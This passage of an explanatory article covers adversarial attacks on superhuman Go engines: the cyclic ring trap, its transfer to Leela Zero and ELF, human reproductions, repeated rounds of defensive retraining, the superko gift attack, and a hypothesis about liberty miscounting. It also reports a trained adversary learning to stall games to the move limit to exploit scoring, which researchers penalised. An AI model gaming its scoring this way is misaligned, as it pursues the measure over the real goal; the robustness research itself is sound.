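Every two extra moves multiply the search needed by 100. This calculation is crude, because once a visit finds the capture, the search sends more visits down the same line, and a real value head may begin to change its estimate before the capture. Other probabilities would give a different multiplier, but the search needed would still grow exponentially with the number of moves.

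The engine has to find the saving move as well as recognize the mistake. The policy head may rate the saving move very low because the ring doesn't seem to need saving, so the search may be slow to try it. The saving move then has to overtake the wrong one in visits. If the wrong move has already received 500,000 visits, the saving move needs about that many too. The same delay made eight visits too few against the pass attack, but there it lasted only a handful of visits.

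In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, gwern suggested a similar explanation for some later attacks on KataGo. The network might not recognise a collapse that is too many moves ahead, and the search might then give the relevant line too few visits to find it.

Even a three-move trap can apparently take hundreds of thousands of visits to find if the network directs the search elsewhere strongly enough. Wang and colleagues also tested the six positions with three-move traps at different amounts of search. The engine solved none at 5,000 visits, two at 50,000, four at 250,000 and five at 500,000. In the remaining position, it still chose the wrong move at a million visits but chose correctly at 2.5 million. These short traps were about as hard as the ten positions that the expert had chosen without regard to trap length.

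### The adversary's own search

The adversary needs very little search. It uses 600 visits a move against Latest's ten million, or about one for every 17,000. More search would probably not help. Wang and colleagues varied the adversary's visits while holding Defended Latest at 4,096, and played around 150 games at each setting. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. Beyond 600, its win rate did not improve and may have fallen.

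Wang and colleagues conclude that the strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. Another possible explanation is that the adversary models the victim imperfectly. A-MCTS-S assumes that the victim plays straight from its policy head, and additional visits explore the consequences of that assumption without correcting it. If the model wrongly predicts that the victim won't defend, a longer search can make a careless move look better supported.

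A-MCTS-R, which runs the victim's search inside the adversary's, corrects the assumption. In one test, the January version of the adversary won every game with only 200 visits when it used A-MCTS-R, but not when it used A-MCTS-S++. The finished version showed no such gain, but in those tests it was already winning nearly all its games.

At a million victim visits, the adversary won 41 of 50 games (82%), compared with 97.3% at 4,096 visits. It had been winning five of the games it lost before making a mistake in each. A-MCTS-R corrected three of these mistakes with 100 simulated victim visits and all five with 100,000. If each correction had led to a win and no other result had changed, the adversary would have won 44 games (88%) with 100 simulated visits and 46 (92%) with 100,000. But simulating 100,000 victim visits would add about 60 million visits to each of the adversary's moves, so the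 attacker would be searching far more than the engine it was attacking.

Wang and colleagues also tested partial simulation in whole games, using a slightly earlier version of the adversary, at 503 million training steps, with 128 visits against a victim with 8,192. Its win rate tended to rise as it simulated more of the victim's visits, but not with every increase. They played only 48 games per setting, so the margin of error could be as large as 14 percentage points. They recommend partial simulation, in both training and play, for future attacks on engines with heavy search. The adversary that won 72% of its games against a victim with ten million visits was trained and played without it.

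## Wins against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other engines

The cyclic adversary trained only against KataGo, so its wins could reflect a weakness specific to that program, in which case users could avoid the ring trap by switching engines. Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and it won a few games against each. People have since argued about what so few wins mean.

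### What the engines have in common

The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero in October 2017 as a near-exact copy of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Volunteers' computers played its training games until the project ended in February 2021. Like KataGo, Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo learned from self-play and combine tree search with a convolutional network with policy and value heads. Leela Zero's last network has 40 blocks of 256 channels, the same as KataGo's Latest network.

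The differences between Leela Zero and KataGo help narrow down the source of the flaw. Leela Zero's network receives only the recent board positions and the colour to play. It lacks KataGo's markers for groups that are short of liberties, and it doesn't predict the final score or the owner of each point. If one of these additions made KataGo misjudge ring-shaped groups, Leela Zero should judge them correctly.

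Four more engines come up in the debate. Sai is an academic engine described in a 2019 paper that Pascutto co-wrote. MiniGo is another independent replication of AlphaZero. Tencent's FineArt and Beijing Shenke Technology's Golaxy are closed-source, but Tseng and colleagues think they probably follow the same design.

### Thirteen wins in 274 games

Wang and colleagues ran the trained adversary against the final network of each engine without further training (zero-shot transfer). The adversary used its normal 600 visits a move. Leela Zero had no time limit and up to 40,000 visits. ELF had 80,000 rollouts (its term for visits), as in its games against professionals. To check the engines' strength, the researchers also played both against Latest at 128 visits, roughly the level at which they consider Latest superhuman. Each engine won most of those games.

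| Opponent | Search per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | 2.7% to 11.6% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | 1.2% to 8.0% |

The intervals overlap too much to tell which engine resists the attack better. The adversary's win rates against both are far below its 97.3% against Latest with 4,096 visits. The amount of search cannot explain that gap, because the adversary still won 72% of its games when Latest used ten million visits.

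FAR AI's *Transfer* page lists two of the wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. These are the largest possible margins for Black and White respectively, because the board has 361 points and the 6.5-point komi reduces Black's margin and increases White's. Leela Zero therefore finished both games with no stones on the board, after 625 and 778 moves. Losing one ring could not cause this on its own. The researchers had switched off resignation, and Leela Zero's network estimates only the chance of winning, so it probably had no basis for choosing a sensible move over a terrible one once the game was lost. The margins reflect how badly its play collapsed after it lost the ring, not the ring's size.

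### The argument over the low rates

In February 2023, commenters discussed the results under the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, previously titled *Go has been un-solved*. One commenter took the attack's poor transfer to Leela Zero as a sign that it did not work on other engines, which would make it a problem with KataGo alone.

Tony Wang replied on behalf of the research team. He said that the adversary's wins against both engines came from capturing rings, and that even a 3.5% win rate clearly demonstrated a flaw. He argued that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human, then rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,245 and rank among the world's top 250, yet the adversary had lost to Wang, a weak amateur.

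The calculation uses the standard Elo formula. A player who wins a fraction p of games against an opponent rated R has an implied rating of

$$R-400\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With p = 0.035, the second term is 576 and the implied rating is 3,252, close to Wang's figure. The sample was small, and the ends of ELF's confidence interval imply ratings of about 3,060 and 3,400. All of these ratings are professional strength.

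The comparison understates how odd the result is, because ELF is much stronger than the top-ranked human. Wang and colleagues rated KataGo using a chain of estimates that puts ELF's final network at 4,395 with 80,000 visits. A real player rated 3,245 would beat it about once in 750 games, whereas the adversary won five games out of 142.

| Evidence | Implied strength of the adversary |
|---|---|
| 97.3% against Latest with 4,096 visits (rated at least 4,500) | above 5,100 |
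| 3.5% against ELF OpenGo (rated 4,395) | about 3,820, close to the best human of 2022 |
| More than 2,300 public games on KGS | 17 kyu, a beginner |

No single rating fits these results. An ordinary beginner would have almost no chance of winning any of the 274 games. According to the European Go Federation's rating formula, which Wang and colleagues quote, a 17 kyu player (taken as 400 points on the federation's scale) would beat the top European professional of 2022 about once in 340,000 games. Nobody has tested the formula across such a large gap, but luck is not a plausible explanation for thirteen wins against two stronger opponents.

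Wang's argument therefore shows that both engines have a weakness the adversary can exploit, but not how serious it is, because a low win rate could have two causes. The engine might judge most rings correctly, in which case the critic's reading was reasonable. Or it might misjudge them as badly as KataGo does, while the adversary usually fails to set one up.

David Wu, KataGo's author, had evidence for the second. He reported in the same discussion that he had entered test positions into Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo by hand, and that the policy and value predictions of all three were badly wrong about cyclic groups, as KataGo's were. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu dated these tests to around 2020 or 2021, before anyone had trained an adversary against KataGo, but was less sure that he had tested MiniGo. He did not give the number of positions or the predictions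 themselves, so his tests support a shared misjudgement but not a comparison of its severity between engines.

The critic withdrew the objection after Wang's reply, accepting that the weakness seemed common among AlphaZero-style engines.

### Why the program transfers so badly

If the engines share the misjudgement, the adversary's search is an obvious possible reason for the drop in win rate from 97% to below 10%. The search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so its predictions were often wrong and, as Wang and colleagues put it, the adversary would be "continually surprised" by the other engines' moves. Tony Wang said that modelling the engines accurately would have taken a lot of extra software work, and he was not sure it would have helped.

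Better predictions might not be enough, because the habits of the adversary's own network also come from KataGo. In the LessWrong discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a self-described experienced Go player explained how this could matter. While the adversary prepares its trap, the victim is far ahead and has many moves that win almost equally easily. Engines differ, largely arbitrarily, in which of these moves they prefer. The adversary can leave a gap in its plan if it has learned that KataGo never plays there. Another engine may play there and ruin the plan without detecting the trap.

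Small differences of this kind add up over a long game. Suppose, in an invented example, that the trap needs 30 replies in a row that don't disturb it. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of disturbing it, the trap survives 97% of the time. If the chance rises to 10%, it survives only 4% of the time:

$$0.999^{30}\approx 0.97,\qquad 0.9^{30}\approx 0.04$$

Two engines could therefore misjudge the finished ring equally badly and still produce very different win rates.

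The commenter added that the adversary often makes mistakes even after it reaches a won position. It plays moves that would let an alert opponent escape, but KataGo rarely does, so the adversary never learns to avoid them. An engine that favors different moves may escape by accident.

Leela Zero may also be harder to trap because it doesn't try to win by more points. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* noted that KataGo also uses its score estimate to choose moves. When KataGo is far ahead, this can lead it to prefer a move that gains a few points over a safe move near the ring. In the six games on the *Transfer* page that the adversary lost to Leela Zero, the margins were 21.5 to 52.5 points, while its published losses to KataGo at 4,096 visits were by more than 150. These margins are consistent with Leela Zero playing safe when ahead, but this explanation is a guess based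 on a few hand-picked games, and nobody has tested whether the difference affects the rings.

Wu expected that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would win consistently. Wang and colleagues did not train one, so their results show only how well an attack built for KataGo works against other engines.

### A person carries out the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also separated the strategy from the program by playing it himself. He studied the adversary's game records to learn how it built and captured rings, then carried out the attack without help from a computer. FAR AI reports his results.

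| Opponent | Setting | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100,000 visits a move | One published win |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits a move | One published win |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits a move | Won 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005 | Normal conditions on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 with 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | KGS | Won every game |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot on the server KGS at the time, with a rank of 9 dan. It runs a customised KataGo, and its operator had no connection to the researchers. In the one game without handicap stones that Pelrine lost, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The ring attack therefore worked in all 15 games.

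The handicap games rule out that Pelrine was winning mainly through ordinary skill. The bot started with nine extra stones, enough for a human professional to beat any opponent, human or computer, practically every time. The handicap also made the attack slightly harder to set up, because the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the beginning. By move 141 he had closed the outer ring, but it had many defects, and the bot could easily have made a living group inside or captured key stones. It did neither, lost its encircled group and resigned at move 227.

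Most of these results concern KataGo. They show that its weakness does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on the adversary having access to KataGo's network. Only the games against Leela Zero are evidence about another engine.

In the game at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 61. At move 95 he passed up a safe connecting move to try to surround Leela Zero's ring, and he completed the encirclement by move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't do so in time. It lost the ring and resigned at move 199. Wang and colleagues note that even top professionals normally cannot beat Leela Zero at this setting. One published win shows that the attack can work at this setting, but not how often it succeeds.

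Pelrine's nine games at 4,096 visits give only a rough estimate of his win rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 93%. Even the lower bound is well above the adversary's 6.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because the adversary faced up to ten times as much search and Pelrine is a far better player. But he was using the adversary's idea, and his results make it hard to attribute the adversary's low win rate to Leela Zero judging rings well.

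Pelrine's way of finishing a game may explain part of the difference. The LessWrong commenter observed that human attackers with a won position almost always close every escape instead of relying on the engine to overlook one. In the illustrated game against JBXKata005, the bot could no longer save its ring after move 189, although the ring still had several liberties. The capture ended the game at move 237. Against Latest with ten million visits, the adversary's traps closed after about eight moves on average, measured by the fastest possible capture. The same commenter said that people are worse than the adversary at setting up the ring because they have practised less and know less about how each engine plays. Their techniques probably work better than the adversary's on an unfamiliar engine.

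### Which engines have actually lost

FAR AI has published games in which Leela Zero lost to the adversary and others in which it lost to Pelrine. ELF OpenGo has also lost to the adversary. The evidence for wins against the other engines is weaker, and the claims about those engines have grown over time.

In February 2023, Tony Wang said that his team had not tested Golaxy or FineArt, but he suspected that they were vulnerable too. He cited a video from the Chinese site Bilibili in which KataGo, Golaxy and FineArt all misjudged positions with cyclic groups. He cautioned that misjudging a test position doesn't mean that an opponent can bring about such a position from an empty board. The team was trying to get access to FineArt. Wang also said that the video's poster seemed to have beaten several versions of KataGo by hand while giving nine stones, which suggests that the poster understood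 the attack well.

FAR AI's July 2023 article *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* was firmer about FineArt, listing it with ELF and Leela Zero as having a similar blind spot. The conference version of Wang and colleagues' paper says that people have independently reproduced the human attack against ELF, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, but it does not name the players or describe the games.

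Tseng and colleagues wrote in a 2024 paper that the attack also works against Golaxy. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* page repeats the claim. The paper's references for these engines describe the programs but do not include games they lost.

| Engine | Lost to the adversary | Lost to a person | Seen to misjudge rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Yes, 8 of 132 games | Yes, to Pelrine | Yes, by Wu |
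| ELF OpenGo | Yes, 5 of 142 games | Reported, player not named | Yes, by Wu |
| FineArt | No test reported | Reported, player not named | Yes, in the Bilibili video |
| Sai | No test reported | Reported, player not named | No separate test reported |
| Golaxy | No test reported | Attack said to work, no game cited | Yes, in the Bilibili video |
| MiniGo | No test reported | No game reported | Yes, by Wu, with some doubt in one account |

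The reports on FineArt and Sai are probably true, because they come from researchers in close contact with the computer Go community and the attack had already worked on similar engines. But they give too little detail to work out a win rate or how much search the engines were using. For Golaxy, the misjudged positions are better evidence than the later statement that the attack works.

Timbers and colleagues' exploiter won most of its games against DeepMind's AlphaZero replica, but the replica does not belong in the table because its losses don't show whether it is vulnerable to the ring trap. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers behind the attack on KataGo said that a final position in an early version of the DeepMind paper did not look like the aftermath of a captured ring. Another participant thought the early exploit sounded like the pass attack and wondered whether the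 DeepMind researchers would have found the ring trap if they had first blocked that easier attack. The later version of the paper doesn't describe how the exploiter wins.

Tseng and colleagues cite another test, from 2024, of an engine that combines convolutional layers with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The engine handled a set of ring positions from Wang and colleagues' games better than KataGo-style networks do, but was still vulnerable to them. Its developers tested it on positions rather than in full games, so the results don't show how often an opponent could beat it.

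## Attacks on engines trained to resist, 2022 to 2026

Leela Zero's training had ended in 2021, but KataGo's continued, so its developer, David Wu, could try to teach the network about rings. In December 2022, a month before Wang and colleagues published the cyclic attack, he began running some self-play games from positions he wrote by hand, in which the attack was already under way. Tseng and colleagues put the initial share of these games at 0.08%. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged.

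KataGo plays both sides of such a game. If the side with the ring ignores the danger, it loses the ring and usually the game. Training then lowers the value head's estimate for similar positions and raises the policy head's probability for the move that saves the ring. Wu had used the same method against the flying dagger joseki.

### The old attack fades and a new one replaces it

*Early adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's website, describes games against a 60-block KataGo network from May 2023 that had undergone five months of ring training. Without search, this network lost 118 of 2,000 games to the original cyclic adversary, which had won every game against Latest when Latest also played without search. With search, the network lost none of 400 games.

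Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training, with the May 2023 network as the new frozen victim. After another 168 million steps, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when the network used 4,096 visits a move, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. The adversary still captured a ring, but built it in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

Wu's training helped. Latest loses most of its games to the original adversary even at a million visits, whereas the May 2023 network lost fewer than half at 4,096. The figure for 100,000 visits is less certain, because seven wins in 40 games are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 33%. But the network apparently needed separate training to rescue a ring on the side of the board after learning to rescue one in the corner, which a person would not need.

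### Following KataGo into 2024

During 2023, KataGo moved to a new 18-block design that is stronger than the 40-block and 60-block networks for the same amount of computing. Tseng and colleagues resumed training the fine-tuned adversary against the new networks, starting with one from August 2023 that played without search. Over several months, they switched to newer versions as the KataGo project released them, and they named the result the continuous adversary.

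The continuous adversary won 65% of games against the strongest network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It forms almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training left fewer ways to attack it, so the adversary had to rely on a narrow one.

*Positional adversarial training*, another FAR AI page, describes one of the adversary's wins against the network at 65,536 visits. The adversary claims an area in the centre, and by move 98 the network's stones loosely surround it. The distinctive inner shape is complete at move 122. The network could still save its ring at move 210, for example by connecting at the point where the adversary plays next. It plays elsewhere, loses the ring at move 217 and loses the game by 128.5 points.

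In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous adversary's games to KataGo's training. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against a network from May 2024. This fix took effect faster than the original one, which had needed several hundred million training steps.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. They call it the big adversary because its rings are oblong and larger than the original ones. In one win against the network at 65,536 visits, the adversary begins with a wide, open formation facing the centre. It spends more than 50 moves playing around the half-formed ring and on the other side of the board before it starts to surround the network's stones at about move 129. It also connects its surrounding stones, which gives them more liberties and may delay the capture beyond the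 depth of the network's search. The network makes its fatal mistake at move 198 by closing the ring, and the capture follows at move 233.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Network's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 1 | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
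| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Big | 65,536 | 35% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

The new attackers' win rates at 4,096 visits rise from 47% to 65% to 75%, but each figure depends partly on how good an attack the training happened to find, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. The big adversary does better than the continuous adversary even against the December network, which it never trained on, and it needed only about a quarter as much additional training. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary had settled on a shape that was hard to improve. The big adversary was still improving when they stopped its training, so 56% may understate how vulnerable the May 2024 network is.

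Tseng and colleagues write in their introduction that fine-tuning brought the old adversary's win rate from 0% back up to 92%, while the body of the paper gives 65%. The two figures almost certainly refer to different amounts of search by the victim. The continuous adversary wins less often as the victim searches more, and an appendix lists a 91% win rate for it beside the 65% at 4,096 visits. The 92% could also belong to the big adversary, because the introduction gives the fine-tuning as 8% as much computing as the defence. That matches the big adversary if one counts all its training beyond the original adversary and all of KataGo's training since December 2022, while the same calculation for the continuous adversary gives 22%. But the big adversary won only 75% of its games at 4,096 visits, so under either reading the 92% would have to come from games in which the victim searched less.

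Kellin Pelrine also beat the December 2023 network by hand. Copying the continuous adversary, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. The network had responded to the danger in time in earlier games, so in this one he distracted it with a valuable capture elsewhere. He threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring, and the same move filled one of the ring's liberties. The network gave up the tail and avoided the connecting move, which would have killed everything. It could then have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere. The big adversary's method was easier to copy, and Pelrine won with it at 4,096 visits on his third try.

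### The gift attack

Every adversary described so far in this section started from one that already built rings. To look for a different attack, Tseng and colleagues went back to an early checkpoint of the original adversary, from before it adopted that strategy, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary makes KataGo give away stones. It wins 91% of games when the network uses 512 visits a move, enough for superhuman play.

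The trick uses a shape called sending-two-returning-one. This invented example shows the bottom-left corner of the board. White (O) is the victim, Black (X) is the adversary, and the white wall is safe.

```
  1. Before        2. White at a    3. Black at b    4. Black at c

  O O O O O O      O O O O O O      O O O O O O      O O O O O O
  X X X X O O      X X X X O O      X X X X O O      X X X X O O
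  . X a O b O      . X O O b O      . X . c X O      . X . X X O
```

In the first position, the black group is dead. It has one eye in the corner but can't make another at a, because Black would have to capture the white stone between a and b, and White can connect that stone to the wall by playing b. Black can't play b because the stone would have no liberties, and playing a would put the whole black group in atari, so White can safely leave the position alone.

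Instead, White plays a. The two white stones now share a single liberty, b, so Black plays there and captures both. White would naturally reply at c to capture the black stone at b, but superko forbids this because it would recreate the first position exactly. White has to play somewhere else. Black then plays c, which gives the previously dead group two eyes, one in the corner and one at a, so it lives.

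Giving away the stones would be pointless even without superko, because White would lose two stones, take one back, and return to the position it started from. With superko, White can recapture only after making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer. That exchange changes the rest of the board, so the recapture no longer repeats a position and becomes legal. The adversary therefore needs a board where the victim has few such threats.

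*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which the victim's estimate of its winning chances reaches 98% by move 24. At moves 117 and 127, the adversary plays into the victim's territory with stones that correct play would capture. The victim first offers two stones at move 206, when the offer is still harmless, and repeats the mistake several times there and on the left side. At move 263, the adversary makes an eye at the top, so the next offer will save its group. The victim makes that offer at move 344. The adversary takes the two stones at move 345, superko forbids the recapture, and move 347 secures the second eye. The victim still seems to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left at move 366, and the adversary wins by 10.5 points.

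Tseng and colleagues find the blunder strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network has an input that marks moves that superko forbids. That input is little help when the victim chooses to play a, because the ban on c begins only after Black's capture. The network has to predict the ban, or the search has to reach it. Superko also rarely changes the right move, so the network has little chance to learn about it in self-play.

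The losing sequence in the gift attack takes only a few moves, so search should find it more easily than a long trap around a ring. Consistent with this, the gift attack weakens much faster than the best ring attacks as visit counts rise. Pelrine reproduced it by hand only when KataGo played without search. At 256 and 512 visits he could set up the shapes, but the engine never offered the stones. He thinks the timing gets harder with more search, because the gift has to look attractive compared with moves elsewhere while the engine searches the local area too little to see what follows.

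During training, the adversary had also learned to prolong games with long ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the software scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that looked good at the cutoff but would have lost if play had continued. They first counted every game that reached the limit as a loss for the adversary, which reduced the share of such games from 59% to 22%. They then penalized stalling more than an ordinary loss, and the share fell to zero.

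After the researchers disclosed the flaw, Wu tested older KataGo networks and found that they also misjudged these positions. He added examples of the positions to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. No published adversary has won with gifts against a network trained on these examples, but nobody has reported trying to fine-tune an adversary to do so, as the researchers did for rings.

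### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Writing positions by hand requires someone who can spot the flaw and show it on a board. Tseng and colleagues also tried an automated approach, starting with Latest and the original cyclic adversary and training the two alternately for nine rounds.

In the defensive half of a round, the researchers froze the adversary and resumed training the engine. The engine played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its ordinary play. When its win rate stopped improving, they froze the engine and trained the adversary against it. In the later rounds, the engine started with a few visits per move and searched more as the adversary improved. The engine therefore faced real attacks that started from an empty board, in a far larger share of its games than KataGo's main training uses for rings.

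Each defence worked against the attack used to train it. The engine soon won more than 95% of its games against the current adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games against all of them. But it rarely won every game, even though the adversary plays very weak Go, and it remained vulnerable at very low visit counts.

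After the ninth defence, the researchers trained a final adversary and did not train the engine further in response. That adversary won 59% of its games against the engine at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, concludes that the engine's resistance did not transfer to adversaries it had not trained against.

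The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did much worse against the engines they trained on, probably because they had got stuck on poor versions of the attack. The researchers had trained two of them only briefly. Those engines were probably no sounder than the final one, since the last adversary beats all of them even at high visit counts.

The final defended engine was also weaker than Latest, which won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Training against the adversary may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers also simplified the rest of the training, for example by using only Tromp-Taylor rules.

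### Fresh attackers and heavier search

Tseng and colleagues tested whether an engine that had learned to resist one family of adversaries could still lose to an unrelated one. They trained a new adversary against only the final defended engine, again starting from the early checkpoint that did not yet build rings. The new adversary still learned to build rings. They call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari.

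It also gets the engine to build bamboo joints, a common and normally very strong shape.

```
  O a O
  O b O
```

A bamboo joint links two pairs of White stones across two empty points. If Black plays one point, White plays the other and the pairs stay connected, so players rely on the joint without filling it in. When the engine's ring is nearly out of liberties, the atari adversary threatens to split one of these joints. The engine connects and loses the entire ring, when it should have captured one of the many adversary stones in atari.

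The atari adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096, and it could not win at 8,192. It depends less on its own search than the other adversaries do, and it still won 13% of its games with no search.

Another test adversary started from the finished cyclic program and learned to pass on its first few turns. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. FAR AI suggests that the passes might make the position unfamiliar to the network, or might suit the long rows of stones that this adversary builds near the edge. When the adversary plays Black, KataGo could answer the first pass with a pass and win on komi, but a default setting prevents that. With that setting off, the adversary loses as Black.

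Tseng and colleagues could not predict which attacks would still work against heavy search. The last adversary of the nine rounds and the big adversary both still worked, although they had trained against victims using at most about 1,000 visits. The gift and atari adversaries, which had both started from the early checkpoint, failed. This suggests that it helps to start from an attack that already beats a searching engine, but the adversary that passes at the start also began from such an attack, and it failed at 4,096 visits. An adversary can also improve abruptly after a long period of little progress, as the original adversary did, so a flat training curve doesn't prove that the engine is safe.

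Extra search repairs some of these weaknesses efficiently. In Tseng and colleagues' tests, it helped much more against the gift and atari adversaries than against the strongest ring adversaries. The retrained engines needed more search to beat those ring adversaries than to beat copies of themselves whose search was held fixed.

### Why the new rings are no harder for people

Across the nine rounds, the rings changed mainly in what they enclosed.

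| Round | The adversary's stones inside the ring |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small living group; the ring itself has an eye |
| 2 | A very large group |
| 4 to 6 | A small group at the edge of the adversary's own territory, which the engine enters and cuts off |
| 7 and 8 | A group containing one to three kos |
| 9 | Four stones in a diamond around an empty point |

A human player can respond in nearly the same way in every case. The stones inside the ring have few liberties and no good defence, so the player should capture them before losing the ring. Once they are gone, the ring has room for eyes and the race is over. Against the atari adversary, the player only has to avoid filling the ring's last spare liberty. Against the gift adversary, the player can connect at b in the diagram or keep the two stones. None of these responses depends on the ring's shape or position.

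Tseng and colleagues turn this comparison into a test of an engine's reliability, which they call human robustness. An engine fails the test if an all-knowing observer could choose some of its turns for a person of ordinary skill to play instead, and the person would consistently get a substantially better result. The person must find the better moves on purpose and without hindsight, which excludes beginners who save a group by accident.

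A player who is asked to take over from the engine at the critical moment has a considerable advantage, because the timing suggests that something may be wrong. Tseng and colleagues allow this because a player who had to choose the moment would need to foresee the engine's mistakes or outplay it throughout the game. Even with this advantage, an ordinary player could not improve on a sound engine's moves. The researchers judge that an amateur could find the right defence against their attacks virtually every time, so none of the retrained engines passes the test.

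### KataGo since May 2024

In his undated Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many hand-added examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because liberties, eye sizes and kos can combine in so many ways that the network will still misjudge some configurations, especially when the ring is large. The big adversary's results are consistent with his account.

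KataGo has changed a great deal since the last published attacks. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger 28-block networks introduced in May 2024, because they would have had to adapt their software first. The release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, mainly concern bug fixes. According to the update log on KataGo's training site, version 1.17.0 of July 2026 was the first official release to support transformer networks, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The project uploaded its first transformers to the main training run in late August and began switching self-play to them. By mid-September one of them was the strongest confidently rated network, although the developers thought that training problems were still limiting the transformers' strength.

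The log contains no mention of ring positions or tests against adversaries, so it is unclear how much ring training the new networks have received. This can't be inferred from their higher rating, because the site calculates ratings only from games between KataGo networks, which seldom build rings against each other. The new design doesn't guarantee resistance to ring attacks either, since a ring adversary won 78% of its games against Tseng and colleagues' own transformer engine at 65,536 visits. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of any KataGo network newer than May 2024.

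## Why the engines misjudge circular groups

Retraining taught the engines to save the circular groups in their training games, but attacks that use slightly different ones still beat them. The engines evidently lack a general method for telling whether a circular group is safe, and nobody has established why. The best-known explanation, from KataGo's author David Wu, concerns how a convolutional network moves information around the board.

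### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu set out his hypothesis in February 2023 in the LessWrong discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He compared a convolutional network to a game of telephone. Information about one end of a long group passes from one point to the next, one step per layer, and the network has to learn each step separately because the layers don't share weights.

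Suppose the network needs to know how many liberties a group has. If E(s) is the set of empty points next to a stone s, the correct number for a group G is the number of distinct points in all these sets together:

$$L(G)=\left|\bigcup_{s\in G}E(s)\right|$$

To calculate this, a program has to remember which points it has already counted. Wu suspects that the network learned a simpler method, which adds up numbers along the group. In this method, a stone s passes to its neighbour t the number

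$$m(s\to t)=|E(s)|+\sum_{u\neq t}m(u\to s)$$

where u runs over the other stones of the group next to s. (Wu adds a correction for empty points that touch the group in several places.) In a line of stones, or a line with branches, the sum stops at the tips and gives the right answer. A ring has no tips. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores a network of connections without recording where it has been. Such code works on branching structures but goes round a loop forever.

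The diagram below shows the invented ring from the account of the cyclic attack, with 20 black stones and the three liberties a, b and c. The position beside it is the same except that one corner stone is white, which leaves an open chain of 19 black stones with the same three liberties. The stone marked s is black.

```
  Ring                     Open chain

  . O O O O O O .          . O O O O O O .
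  O X X X X X X O          O O X X X X X O
  O s O O O O X O          O s O O O O X O
  O X O . . O X O          O X O . . O X O
  O X O . . O X O          O X O . . O X O
  O X O O O O X O          O X O O O O X O
  O X X X X X X O          O X X X X X X O
  . O O a b c O .          . O O a b c O .
```

To keep the illustration simple, suppose that the count travels only clockwise and moves one stone per layer.

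| Layers completed | Count at s in the open chain | Count at s in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 26 | 3 | 3 |
| 29 | 3 | 6 |
| 40 | 3 | 6 |

In the open chain, the count stays at three because no more numbers arrive from beyond the white corner stone. In the ring, the same three liberties are counted again at s on a second lap. If counts also travelled anticlockwise, each liberty would be counted at s from both sides sooner.

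Nobody has shown that KataGo counts liberties this way, but such an error would matter in this example. Black has three liberties and loses the race against the white stones inside the ring, but it would win with six.

Small loops, such as four stones in a square, should cause no trouble. A few convolutional layers can cover the square, and it appears in almost every game. Wu thinks large rings whose safety is in doubt are too rare for training to favour a more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that this combination of convolutions and scarce data was the main reason for the error, though he said he had no direct confirmation.

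### Liberty counts that KataGo already has

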